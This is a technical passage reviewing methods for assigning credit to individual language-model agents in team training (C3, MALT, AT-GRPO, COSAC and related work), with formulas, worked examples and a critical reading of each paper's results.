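The offset does cause trouble in comparisons between agents or between decision points, because it differs from one to the next. In the example, the solver's removal credit averages 0.6 and the planner's −0.1, which shows that the team needs a solver but not which agent did its own job better. The same problem arises when comparing one agent's messages on two problems. Suppose the Thinker's team normally solves one problem 70% of the time and another 30%, and on each the Thinker writes a message that raises the rate by 20 points. Both messages have an advantage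 of +0.2. If the Solver alone solves the easier problem 90% of the time and the harder one 10%, their removal credits are 0 and +0.4. A developer who collected the highest-credit messages as examples for later training would keep one and discard the other, though both improved equally on what the Thinker usually writes.

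## Replacing one message and running the team again from that point

Replacement credit compares a message only with others that the same agent could have written in its place, so it avoids the offset that makes removal credits hard to compare. The later agents also read the same kind of text as usual, which answers Chen and colleagues' objection to deletion. Their method, C3, estimates replacement credit by restarting the team from points in recorded runs.

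### Sampling alternatives and finishing the run

C3 holds the current model fixed while it collects data. It runs the team, keeps the trace, and goes back to a decision point. The agent whose turn it is writes $n$ messages in the same context, and the rest of the team finishes the run from each of them, once or several times. If message $a_j$ gets $c_j$ continuations with rewards $R_{j,1},\dots,R_{j,c_j}$, its estimated value is

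$$\hat Q_j=\frac{1}{c_j}\sum_{m=1}^{c_j}R_{j,m}.$$

Its credit is that value minus the average value of the other messages, weighted by how many continuations each had:

$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-b_{-j},\qquad b_{-j}=\frac{\sum_{k\neq j}c_k\hat Q_k}{\sum_{k\neq j}c_k}.$$

The quantity $b_{-j}$ is a leave-one-out baseline, because it leaves out the continuations of the message it judges. (Removal credit, confusingly, also goes by the name of leave-one-out credit.)

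In the earlier counting problem, the planner writes two plans, one right and one faulty, and the solver answers four times after each. If the solver reaches 47 three times after the right plan and once after the faulty one, the values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the right plan gets +0.5 and the faulty plan −0.5. The true success rates in the example are 0.8 and 0.4, so the estimated gap of 0.5 is slightly larger than the true gap of 0.4. With four continuations each, the right plan scores higher in 81% of such comparisons, ties in 14% and scores lower in 5%. With one continuation each, it scores higher in only 48% and ties in 44%.

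The right plan's advantage was +0.2, though, and in this comparison even the true success rates would give it +0.4. The difference arises because the second plan is drawn at random. Half the time it will also be right, and the credit will average zero; the other half it will be faulty, and the credit will average +0.4. Over both cases, the right plan's average credit is +0.2, which equals its advantage.

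The general proof is similar. Each continuation is a fair sample of what happens after its message, so the average of $\hat Q_j$ is $Q(h,a_j)$. The other messages are independent draws from the agent's own policy, so their values average $V(h)$, and so does any weighted mean of them whose weights were fixed in advance. Subtracting gives the advantage, $Q(h,a_j)-V(h)$. If a developer kept sampling continuations until one succeeded, the weights would depend on the rewards and the proof would fail. Chen and colleagues call their credit exact in the sense that its average equals the advantage, though each estimate still has sampling error.

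Unlike CCPO, C3 needs no special rule for the last agent. If the solver writes four answers to the same plan and two are right, each right answer gets $1-\tfrac13=+0.67$ and each wrong one −0.67.

The baseline itself is less of a novelty than it looks. When every message has the same number of continuations, simple algebra gives

$$\hat Q_j-b_{-j}=\frac{n}{n-1}\big(\hat Q_j-\bar Q\big),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the plain average of all $n$ values. Apart from a constant factor, then, this is GRPO's comparison without the division by the standard deviation. The change that matters is in the group. GRPO on whole runs compares a solver that received a good plan with one that received a bad plan, whereas C3 compares only answers to the same plan.

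In its last step, C3 assigns each message's credit to every token in that message, then uses that credit in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method that limits how much one batch can change the model.

### What a restart has to restore

Everything above assumes that a continuation behaves as the original run would have behaved after the same message. Let $\tau_{<u}$ be the trace up to decision point $u$, and let $S_u$ be everything that can affect the rest of the run at that moment, including files, databases and the internal state of tools. An exact restart requires

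$$P(\text{rest of run}\mid S_u,a)=P(\text{rest of run}\mid \tau_{<u},a)$$

for every message $a$ the agent might write. Chen and colleagues express this by saying that the trace is the state. Tools can meet the condition in two ways, and they can also break it.

If an agent has searched the web and the trace contains the page it received, a restart supplies that recorded page, even if the website has since changed.

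Later in the run, an agent questions a simulated customer, played by a language model that reads only the recorded conversation. The customer's replies are resampled in each continuation and may differ, but they could also have been different in the original run. Averaging over more continuations reduces the noise this adds.

A restart may depend on hidden state, which the trace doesn't record. For example, a coding agent may have edited a file when the trace records only that it saved the file. Restarting from a clean copy loses the edit, while restarting in the same working folder keeps both the edit and any changes the previous continuation made. Running more continuations doesn't fix either problem, but a snapshot of the folder taken at the decision point does, because it records the hidden state.

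A random draw can also create hidden state. If the simulator had privately drawn a budget for the customer at the start of the run, drawing a new one at the restart could contradict what the customer had already said.

C3 restores the whole trace up to the decision point, not just what the current agent reads, because later agents may read other parts of it. Suppose two solvers work in parallel without seeing each other's answers, and a third agent merges the answers. To judge the second solver's message, C3 has to restore the first solver's message too, because the merging agent will read both.

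In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Exact Is Easier*, Chen and colleagues said that cooperating language models in general have no hidden state. In the October 2026 version, they treat the absence of hidden state as a condition that a system may or may not meet. The teams they trained meet it because they solve mathematics problems without tools, and a program builds each agent's prompt by pasting the problem and earlier messages into a template. The training results therefore do not show how well the method would work for a team that edits files.

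### Ten messages instead of sixteen

For a two-agent team, C3 samples a small tree of messages. The first agent, the Reasoner, writes two messages, and the second, the Actor, writes four answers after each. A checker scores the eight answers, and C3 uses every score twice. It compares the scores of the four answers under each Reasoner message to credit the Actor, and it compares the average scores of the two groups to credit the Reasoner. The tree contains 2 + 8 = 10 messages, while eight full runs would need 16 to yield the same number of scores.

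The saving comes from sampling fewer Reasoner messages. C3 samples two per problem, where eight full runs would sample eight, but it scores each on four answers instead of one.

The tree also changes how much each agent influences the training update. Chen and colleagues' two agents share weights, and the training rule counts every token in a batch equally, whichever agent wrote it. Each problem contributes eight Actor messages and two Reasoner messages, so if the messages are of similar length, the Actor's part of the update counts about four times as much as it would in the true gradient. Each message's credit is unbiased, but the combined update points in a somewhat different direction from the gradient of the team's reward. Multiplying the Reasoner's credits by four would correct this. If each agent had its own weights, the imbalance would only be a difference in learning rate.

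In longer teams, eight scores don't go far. Dividing them evenly over five or more decision points leaves fewer than two alternatives at some of them, and a single message has nothing to be compared with. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider a budget that grows with the team, with four alternatives at every decision point. A chain of ten agents then needs 40 continuations. Since a restart at the first agent reruns the whole chain and a restart at the last agent produces only one message, a chain of $K$ agents writes

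$$4\,\big(K+(K-1)+\dots+1\big)=2K(K+1)$$

messages, or 220 for ten agents. Forty full runs would write 400. The saving stays close to a half, but the total grows with the square of the length. Zhang's survey of multi-agent training cites up to 300 helpers and 4,000 coordinated steps for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A chain of 4,000 messages would need about 32 million messages per problem, so at that scale C3 could credit only a sample of the decision points.

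### Training with short messages

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with two methods that learn from full runs. MAPPO trains a central critic whose input is everything the agents read. MAGRPO applies GRPO to whole runs of the team, so the agents share a reward that is compared with a group baseline. All three methods had eight scored answers per problem.

For the main comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for five passes over 7,500 competition problems. They limited each message to 512 tokens and repeated the training with five random seeds. The three-agent team adds a Verifier, which checks the Actor's solution and writes the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five seeds.

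| Team | Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 |
| | MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 |
| | C3 | 82.8 | 7.9 | 96.3 |
| Three agents | MAPPO | 75.8 | 6.7 | 95.8 |
| | MAGRPO | 62.1 | 7.3 | 79.6 |
| | C3 | 78.6 | 7.8 | 95.9 |

With two agents, C3 beats MAGRPO on MATH500 by 8.28 points, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. Random variation between training runs can't plausibly explain a difference this large and consistent. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the difference is 2.67 points, with an interval of −0.80 to 6.13. CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school problems, and GSM8K, a similar set in English, both leave little room for improvement. The two methods differ by 0.09 points on GSM8K.

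The three-agent results are closer. C3 led MAPPO by 2.8 points on MATH500 and used 418 million training tokens, against 616 million for MAPPO and 703 million for MAGRPO. But adding the third agent raised MAPPO's score and lowered C3's by 4.2 points. MAGRPO did badly, and its standard deviation on CMATH across the five seeds was only 0.8 points, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the result.

Results with other models were less clear. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B. With that model, C3 scored 63.6% on MATH500, below MAGRPO's 64.7%, but led on GSM8K with 87.0% against 85.2% for MAPPO. C3 also did better on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, but solved only 8.0% of them, against 6.4% for MAGRPO.

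In an experiment from the earliest version, the restarts clearly mattered more to C3's lead than leaving a message's own value out of its baseline. When Chen and colleagues replaced the restarts with full runs, average accuracy on the mathematics tests fell from 90.7% to 86.5%. When they kept the restarts but included a message's own value in the baseline, it fell to 89.2%. The second drop is odd because, by the formula above, that change only multiplies the credits by a constant, one half for the Reasoner's two messages and three quarters for the Actor's four. The drop may have occurred because these constants make the Actor's share of the update even larger.

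The comparison with MAPPO also doesn't fully isolate the effect of credit assignment, because Chen and colleagues' version of MAPPO standardizes its credits over the batch and divides them by message length, while C3 does neither.

### Training with longer messages

Most of C3's lead disappears when the agents can write longer messages. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens per message and trained each method once, on 10,000 problems in total. They tested each trained model five times, so the small variation they report is between tests of the same model and doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

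| Method | MATH500 | Minerva | AMC23 | AIME 2024–25 | Average | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 88.5 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 28.6 | 63.0 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 88.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 | 191.9 |
| MAGRPO, before divergence | 89.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 30.1 | 64.0 | – |
| MAGRPO, final model | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 213.6 |
| C3 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 81.1 | 30.6 | 65.3 | 120.0 |

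When C3 is compared with the last MAGRPO model saved before training diverged, its lead on MATH500 shrinks from 8.28 points to 0.5. Its lead over MAPPO shrinks from 13.5 points to 0.6. Averaged over the four tests, C3 leads MAPPO by 1.1 points. Most of that comes from AMC23, where its 2.8-point lead is about one problem out of 40.

The untrained team is a more informative comparison. It scored 62.9% on MATH500 with the 512-token limit, according to the earliest version of the paper. With 2,048 tokens it scores 88.5%, higher than any trained team scored with 512. Little of that 25.6-point gap comes from using greedy decoding in one case and sampling in the other. The teams trained under the short limit probably learned, in large part, to finish before they ran out of tokens. The limit may also help explain a result in *Exact Is Easier*, where a single trained agent scored 48.1% and the two-agent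 MAPPO team scored 69.3%. Chen and colleagues attributed that difference to the team's architecture, but two agents with 512 tokens each also have twice as many tokens in total.

Teaching a team to be concise still tests credit assignment, and C3 passed that test by a wide margin. But the result doesn't show whether better credit makes a team better at mathematics. The second experiment doesn't settle that question either. It had about a quarter as much training, and the untrained team already solved 88.5% of MATH500, which left little room to improve. AIME left plenty of room, and there C3 gained 2.0 points while MAPPO gained 1.3.

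The saving in computation was more robust than the accuracy gain. C3 used 44% fewer training tokens than MAGRPO and 37% fewer than MAPPO. The saving over MAPPO is almost exactly what would be expected from writing 10 messages instead of 16.

After MAGRPO's training diverged, its final model solved 2.4% of the primary-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 93.8% for the untrained team. The earlier model had performed about as well as MAPPO, so something went wrong late in training. Noisier credit could contribute to such a collapse, and MAGRPO had already done poorly with three agents. But one run can't show how often this would happen or whether a lower learning rate would prevent it.

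### MALT: scoring the tree once

Branching from a shared context is older than C3. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a Generator that drafts an answer, a Verifier that criticizes the draft, and a Refiner that writes the final answer. For each training question, the Generator writes three drafts, the Verifier writes three critiques of each draft, and the Refiner writes three answers to each critique. That makes 39 messages, 27 of which are scored answers. The value of a critique is the average score of the three answers below it, and the value of a draft is the average value of its three critiques.

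These averages estimate the same quantity as C3's $\hat Q_j$. A flawed draft that the other agents reliably repair gets a high value, which is right if the team's result is what matters. MALT then discards much of this information by labelling a message correct if its value exceeds 0.5 and incorrect otherwise. Two drafts with values of 0.9 and 0.6 on an easy question are both labelled correct, and two with values of 0.4 and 0.1 on a hard question are both labelled incorrect. C3 would favour the better draft in both cases.

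Motwani and colleagues first trained each agent to imitate its correct messages. They then trained the Verifier and the Refiner on pairs of a correct and an incorrect message from the same context, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in a pair more likely relative to the other. They collected the data only once, from the untrained model, so a draft's label may no longer match its value once training changes the Refiner. C3 instead collects new continuations as the model changes.

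With Llama 3.1-8B, MALT scored 57.25% on the MATH test, which Motwani and colleagues describe as a relative improvement of 15.66% over the same model. That figure compares a trained team, whose answer is a majority vote over three runs, with one untrained agent answering once. An untrained team with the same voting scored 53.50%, so training added 3.75 points. Without voting, the trained team scored 52.25% on MATH and the untrained team 51.75%, while on GSM8K the trained team did slightly worse, at 83.50% against 84.75%. Motwani and colleagues say that the trained agents solved new problems but sometimes hallucinated, and that voting filtered out the hallucinations.

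The gain was larger for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. MALT raised the team's score on GSM8K from 60.50% to 71.00% without voting.

The full tree doesn't scale to long chains of agents. With three messages at every point, a chain of ten agents would need 59,049 final answers per question. C3 avoids this by restarting from points along a recorded run, so the number of continuations grows only linearly with the number of decision points.

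### AT-GRPO: scoring each message on the spot

One can also avoid the cost of continuations by not running them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, take this route with a method called AT-GRPO. At each turn, each agent writes four candidate messages in the same context, and a program scores them immediately. The score of agent $i$ at turn $t$ is

$$r_{t,i}=\alpha\,r^{\text{team}}_t+r^{\text{loc}}_{t,i},$$

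a team reward plus a reward for the agent's own task, with $\alpha=1$ in the experiments. AT-GRPO grades the four scores against each other as GRPO does, and continues the run from the best candidate only. A team of two agents working for four turns writes at most 32 messages. With four alternatives at each of the same eight decision points, C3 would write 144.

An immediate score can miss a message's later effects. In Zhao and colleagues' programming team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The tester's own reward is the rate at which a known correct solution passes its tests. A trivial test that every program passes would earn full marks, although it would never help the coder find a mistake. The team reward is the rate at which the coder's program passes the official tests. If the program doesn't change while the tester writes, the team reward is the same for all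 four candidates and doesn't affect how they compare.

Continuing from the best candidate also means that each agent reads the best of four messages from its partner during training, but in use it reads whichever message the partner writes. So AT-GRPO's signal doesn't in general give the correct gradient for the team's final reward. It can still work well when the immediate score predicts the final result well, as it may in a puzzle where a program can check each move.

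The results fit that description fairly well. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two-agent teams running on Qwen3-8B, with both agents sharing one model under AT-GRPO.

| Task | Untrained team | GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 |
| Plan-Path (finding a route on a grid) | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 |
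| CodeContests (programming) | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 |

The gain on Sokoban is by far the largest. On CodeContests and OlympiadBench, AT-GRPO mostly avoids the damage that ordinary GRPO does, and adds less than a point to the untrained team's score. Giving each agent its own weights raised AIME 2024 to 57.0% and LiveCodeBench to 33.1%, but made little difference on the other four tasks.

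Zhao and colleagues attribute GRPO's worse results to biased credit, because runs of the same problem have different histories by the second turn and GRPO averages over all of them. But the rule about baselines implies that an average over other runs adds noise and no bias, whatever their histories were. Comparing messages from the same context would be the remedy either way, since it removes that noise. They didn't test a version that continues the run to the end from each candidate message, so their results can't separate the benefit of the shared context from the effect of immediate scores.

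Zhao and colleagues did show that agents can learn to depend heavily on each other. On Plan-Path with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, two agents trained separately and then combined solved 16% of the tasks, while two trained together, each with its own weights, solved 96%. When the two models trained together swapped roles, the score fell to 6%.

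## Estimating each agent's share from ordinary training runs

C3 has to score every continuation it runs. On mathematics problems, a program can do this with very little computation, but when scoring requires a human reader or an hour of software tests, the extra scores become the main burden. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid them with COSAC, a method they first posted under the name CAPO. It fits a simple formula to the scores from ordinary training runs and uses it to estimate each agent's contribution. COSAC is meant for teams whose agents act in a fixed order and receive one score at the end.

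### The quantity COSAC estimates

The target is the sequential advantage from the planner and solver example, the same quantity that C3 estimates by restarting runs. Deshmukh and colleagues derive it from what they call the Sequential Aristocrat Utility. Once the agents before agent $k$ have acted, the team can expect some average reward. The utility subtracts that average from the reward the team actually gets:

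$$U_k=R-\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}].$$

The sequential advantage $A_k$ is the average of $U_k$ over everything the later agents might do. It equals the expected reward after agent $k$'s message minus the expected reward before it.

They justify this baseline with a measure called learnability, which is how much a change of action shifts an agent's average signal, divided by the noise in that signal. A baseline that depends only on earlier actions affects only the noise, and the average reward given those actions minimizes the noise among all such baselines. The proof makes no assumption about the reward. But learnability measures noise in the credit, while the noise that hinders training is in the gradient. Li and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes gradient noise, the weighted average $b^\star$.

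### Fitting the reward as a sum

Two runs of a team rarely share a history, so averages that depend on the history are hard to estimate from a small batch. COSAC avoids this problem by assuming that the expected reward is a sum of separate terms, one per agent: $f(a)=\sum_k\varphi_k(a_k)$. Researchers have split team rewards this way since at least 2002, though often inside learned critics and for agents that act simultaneously.

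1. The team runs $N$ times and receives $N$ scores.
2. COSAC turns each run into a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each action taken. If the planner's options are the right and the faulty plan, and the solver's are 47 and 53, a run with the right plan and the answer 47 becomes $(1,0\mid 1,0)$.
3. It picks the terms that best predict the scores, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large terms. Statisticians call this ridge regression. If $\Psi$ holds the rows and $r$ the scores, the solution is $\hat\varphi=(\lambda I+\Psi^\top\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^\top r$.
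4. It puts the fitted terms into the formula for $A_k$. The terms of the agents before $k$ appear in both averages and cancel, which leaves

$$\hat A_k=\underbrace{\hat\varphi_k(a_k)-\mathbb{E}_{a'_k}[\hat\varphi_k(a'_k)]}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]\big)}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

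5. To estimate the indirect effect, the later agents write $L$ continuations after agent $k$'s actual message and $L$ more after fresh messages from agent $k$. COSAC looks up the fitted terms for what they wrote and takes the difference. Nobody scores these continuations.

As a side effect, the penalty makes a rare answer look worse than an equally good common one. With a single agent, the fitted term for an action is its total reward divided by $n+\lambda$, where $n$ is the number of times the action occurred. At $\lambda=1$, an answer that occurred once and earned 0.5 gets a term of 0.25, while an answer that occurred seven times with the same average reward gets 0.44. Subtracting the batch's average reward before fitting would remove this distortion.

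In the earlier example, the planner writes the right plan half the time. The solver answers 47 in 80% of runs after the right plan and in 40% after the faulty one. Suppose the checker also deducts 0.1 for the right plan because it is longer. With plenty of runs and a small penalty, the fit amounts to −0.1 for the right plan, 0 for the faulty plan, 1 for the answer 47 and 0 for the answer 53.

| Message | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Credit |
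|---|---|---|---|
| Right plan | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Faulty plan | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 47 after the right plan | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 53 after the right plan | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 47 after the faulty plan | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| 53 after the faulty plan | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

The right plan's direct effect is its score of −0.1 minus the planner's average of −0.05, which gives −0.05. Its indirect effect is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, because the solver is that much more likely to write 47 after this plan. Without the 0.1 deduction, the planner's direct effect would be zero and all of its credit would come through the solver.

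*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) had already made a similar split, separating an action's effect through later agents from its effect through the environment. It uses the split to explain a finished run, whereas COSAC uses its split for training.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether the indirect effect was useful by leaving it out. In simple games where agents had no particular tendency to copy the agent before them, using only the direct effect worked as well or slightly better, because sampling continuations added little but noise. When agents almost always copied at the start of training, the full method did clearly better. Later agents in language-model teams read the earlier messages, which is a strong reason to include the indirect effect.

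### Why old runs go stale

COSAC updates the agents one at a time from a single batch of runs. By the time it updates the solver, it has already changed the planner, but the runs still contain the old planner's messages. If the planner's update raised its rate of correct plans from 50% to 75%, half of the solver's data would still follow faulty plans, even though the new planner writes them only a quarter of the time.

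One remedy is to reweight the runs, counting those with the right plan 1.5 times and those with the faulty plan 0.5 times, which restores the correct average. But for a later agent, each run must be weighted by the product of the weights for all the agents already updated. If nine agents have each shifted this much, the average squared weight is $1.25^9\approx 7.5$, so a few runs dominate the update. Deshmukh and colleagues compare COSAC with HA-GRPO, a method of this kind.

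COSAC needs no weights to compute a credit. The credit of an answer after a given plan depends on the solver and any agents after it, and if the agents are updated in running order, none of these has changed yet. The agents could also be updated in another order, because the unscored continuations come from the current agents. But the mix of plans in the batch is still out of date, so COSAC gives faulty plans too much of the solver's update, even though it credits each of the solver's answers fairly.

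Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, study this leftover problem. They limit how far each update may move an agent, with a bound $\delta$ on the divergence between its old and new policies, and derive a guaranteed minimum improvement for the team. The guarantee includes a penalty for the shift in what the agents read. For $n$ agents, the penalty is proportional to

$$\tfrac{n(n+1)}{2}\sqrt{\delta}\ \text{ with old runs,}\qquad n\sqrt{\delta}\ \text{ with new runs after every update.}$$

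With four agents the multipliers are 10 and 4, and with ten agents they are 55 and 10. These are worst cases, and the fix requires a new batch of scored runs for every agent, which COSAC tries to avoid. TeamTR outperformed single-agent and sequentially trained baselines by 7.1% on average. It gives every message in a run the same score, so finer credit did not contribute to that gain.

### How wrong the credit can be

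Let $\varepsilon(a)=\hat f(a)-f(a)$ be the error of the fitted reward. The error in agent $k$'s credit, with the indirect effect computed exactly, is then

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}].$$

If no prediction is off by more than 0.1, no credit can be off by more than 0.2. In the planner's case, that would be enough to wipe out an advantage of +0.2. The bound that Deshmukh and colleagues prove shows where the error enters:

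$$|\Delta_k|\le\mathbb{E}[\delta_k]+\max|\varepsilon|\cdot\max_{a_k,a'_k}\lVert\pi_{>k}(\cdot\mid a_k)-\pi_{>k}(\cdot\mid a'_k)\rVert_1.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the most that agent $k$'s own action can change the prediction error, and the distance at the end measures how strongly the later agents react to that action. If the error is the same whatever agent $k$ does and no later agent reacts, the error does not change the credit. If the reward is a sum and there are enough runs to determine its terms, the only remaining bias comes from the penalty.

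For the variance, let $m$ be the number of later agents, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $B$ the largest fitted term. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest positive eigenvalue of $\Psi^\top\Psi/N$, which measures how well the runs cover the actions. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_k)\le\frac{2(1+m)R_{\max}^2}{\lambda+N\kappa}+\frac{4m^2B^2}{L}.$$

The last agent has $m=0$, so its bound does not depend on the team's size. For the others, Deshmukh and colleagues describe the growth as at most linear in the number of later agents. This is true of the noise from the fit, on the left, but the bound on noise from sampling continuations grows with the square of $m$ unless $L$ also grows. In their language-model experiments, $L$ was 4.

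### Tests on small games

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the theory on bandits, games that end after each agent makes one choice. Each agent picks one of four actions after seeing the previous agent's pick, and the team receives a noisy reward. A computer can calculate the true credits exactly by going through all the actions.

With 16 agents and a reward that was the sum of their contributions, COSAC's mean squared error was about half of C3's, a thirtieth of shared reward's and a forty-sixth of HA-GRPO's. The lead over shared reward is weak evidence that COSAC's credits are accurate. If the agents' contributions are independent and equally variable, shared reward's error for each agent comes from the other 15, and giving every agent zero credit would be about 15 times more accurate. COSAC also had to fit 64 terms to 16 scores in this test, so it can't have recovered much detail.

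A more useful test is whether the team learns. Deshmukh and colleagues measure this with regret, the gap between the reward of the best available choices and the average reward of the team's current policies. They normalize regret so that games with different rewards are comparable, and report the area under its curve over training. A smaller area means the team learned faster or ended closer to the best choices. The table averages over rewards with different amounts of interaction between agents.

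| Agents | COSAC | Shared reward | HA-GRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.218 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.273 |

Shared reward works better with two agents. COSAC matches it with four and has 18% less regret with ten, the largest team in the training tests. Each setting was tested on 300 random games, so these differences are not due to chance. They are much smaller than the thirtyfold difference in credit error, as one would expect if noise in shared reward mostly averages out over many updates.

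C3 did poorly largely because of the budget, which gave every method the same number of actions in scored runs. With ten agents, this allowed C3 25 rounds of training and the other methods 300. The budget did not count COSAC's unscored continuations, 64 per agent. These take almost no compute in a game with four actions, but in a team of language models the later agents have to generate them as text. Chen and colleagues' C3 also requires this kind of text.

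### XOR, or when contributions don't add up

COSAC's basic form depends on the reward being close to a sum. Li and colleagues object to assumptions of this kind for language-model teams, because a message's effect depends heavily on its context. For example, when a coder and a tester must use the same function name, all that matters is that their choices match.

The standard example is XOR. Two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their picks differ. Any sum of separate terms satisfies

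$$f(0,0)+f(1,1)=f(0,1)+f(1,0),$$

but in this game the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. If all four combinations are equally common, the best fit predicts 0.5 for each, and both agents receive zero credit whatever they do. Yet an agent that sees the other's pick, and copies it half the time, deserves +0.5 for picking the other number and −0.5 for copying.

Redundant agents cause a milder version of the problem. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses it with two agents that each decide whether to repair a part. Suppose one working part is enough and is worth 1. If all combinations of decisions are equally common, an additive fit gives each repair a value of 0.5, so two repairs look best whenever a repair costs less than 0.5, even though the second is wasted. Two critics who catch the same mistake in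 a draft would likewise both look useful.

Adding a feature for every pair of actions fixes the problem with XOR. Two agents with four actions each then have 8 single-action terms and 16 pair terms. Deshmukh and colleagues fitted the model with and without the pair terms to 64 runs of a game that mixes a sum with an XOR reward, which depends on whether the two agents' picks add up to an even number.

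| Weight on the XOR part | Variance explained, separate terms | Variance explained, with pairs | Second agent's credit error, separate terms | Second agent's credit error, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.026 | 0.099 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.452 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.742 | 0.643 |

Including pairs helps once a modest part of the reward comes from interaction, and reduces accuracy somewhat when none does. The same pattern held in training. On pure XOR, COSAC with separate terms had a regret of 0.144, worse than shared reward's 0.104, and including pairs lowered it to 0.084. On a pure sum, including pairs raised COSAC's regret from 0.160 to 0.183, still below shared reward's 0.215. A developer who doesn't know how the agents interact loses little by including pairs in a team of two.

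Larger teams need many more pair terms. For ten agents with four actions each, the fit has 40 single-agent terms and 720 pair terms, and it can still fail to capture a reward that depends on three agents at once.

Some interactions do less damage. In a simulation, five robot arms placed weights on a beam and earned a reward for how level it was, which depends on all the placements together. COSAC's average reward over training was 0.963, compared with 0.950 for shared reward. When the placements were shaky, the averages were 0.950 and 0.927, though COSAC's final reward was slightly lower than shared reward's. Deshmukh and colleagues tuned the settings for COSAC and then used them for every method, so its small lead is weak evidence that it works better.

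### Two experiments with language models

Agents can send many different messages rather than choosing among four actions, so COSAC has to sort the messages into a few bins before it can fit a model. The sorting method depends on the task.

For ARC, a set of four-choice school science questions, the bin is the letter an agent chose, with a fifth bin for messages without a valid letter. Four agents running on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, answered in turn. Each had its own trainable adapter and read its predecessors' reasoning and answers. The fit ignores the reasoning, so two messages with the same letter have the same direct effect. Their indirect effects can differ because later agents read the whole text before answering.

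In one run, the question was which material spreads out to fill a larger container. The four agents answered air, water, water and air, and the team scored 0.5. Shared reward gave all four agents −0.016. COSAC gave the two that correctly answered air +0.040 and +0.138, and the two that answered water −0.109 each, so at least the signs were right.

The team's reward was the share of correct answers, a score for agreeing on the correct answer, or an equal mix of the two. COSAC had a larger area under the learning curve than shared reward, HA-GRPO and C3 in all three cases. Its lead was largest with the agreement score, which is evidence in the method's favor because that score is not a sum of one term per agent. The share of correct answers is exactly such a sum, so it suits COSAC by design.

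However, Deshmukh and colleagues used only ten questions and trained a separate team on each one, for 25 rounds of eight runs, so a team could do well by learning to repeat one letter. C3 had only two base runs per round, to keep its number of scores similar to the other methods', although comparing a letter with an answer key takes almost no compute. The COSAC and C3 jobs each had a limit of three hours, compared with an hour and a half for shared reward and HA-GRPO.

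The other experiment used MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. Four agents running on Qwen3-1.7B worked in sequence, and unit tests scored the final program. A small language model, MiniLM, converts each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and COSAC groups similar messages into four to eight bins per agent. The fit has a term for each bin and for each pair of bins from different agents. With eight bins per agent, that makes 32 single-bin terms and 384 pair terms, while all 30 rounds of training produce 360 runs per task. COSAC carries the fit over from round to round and gives older runs less weight. The bins describe code crudely, since two programs that differ in one character may land in the same bin even if only one of them works.

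The area under the training-reward curve, averaged over ten tasks and three repetitions, was 0.948 for COSAC and 0.867 for shared reward. About four fifths of the difference comes from one task, converting degrees to radians, where COSAC scored 0.964 and shared reward 0.305. On the other nine tasks, COSAC averaged 0.946 and shared reward 0.929. COSAC was ahead on four of the ten tasks, behind on four and level on two.

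COSAC also trained with four times the learning rate used for shared reward. Deshmukh and colleagues chose this rate because COSAC's credits are about a quarter the size of shared reward's in a team of four. But AdamW, the optimizer they used for ARC, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller credits barely shrink its steps. If they also used AdamW for programming, COSAC took steps roughly four times as large, which could explain its faster learning even if its credit assignment was no better. Running shared reward at the higher rate would show whether the learning rate explains the difference.

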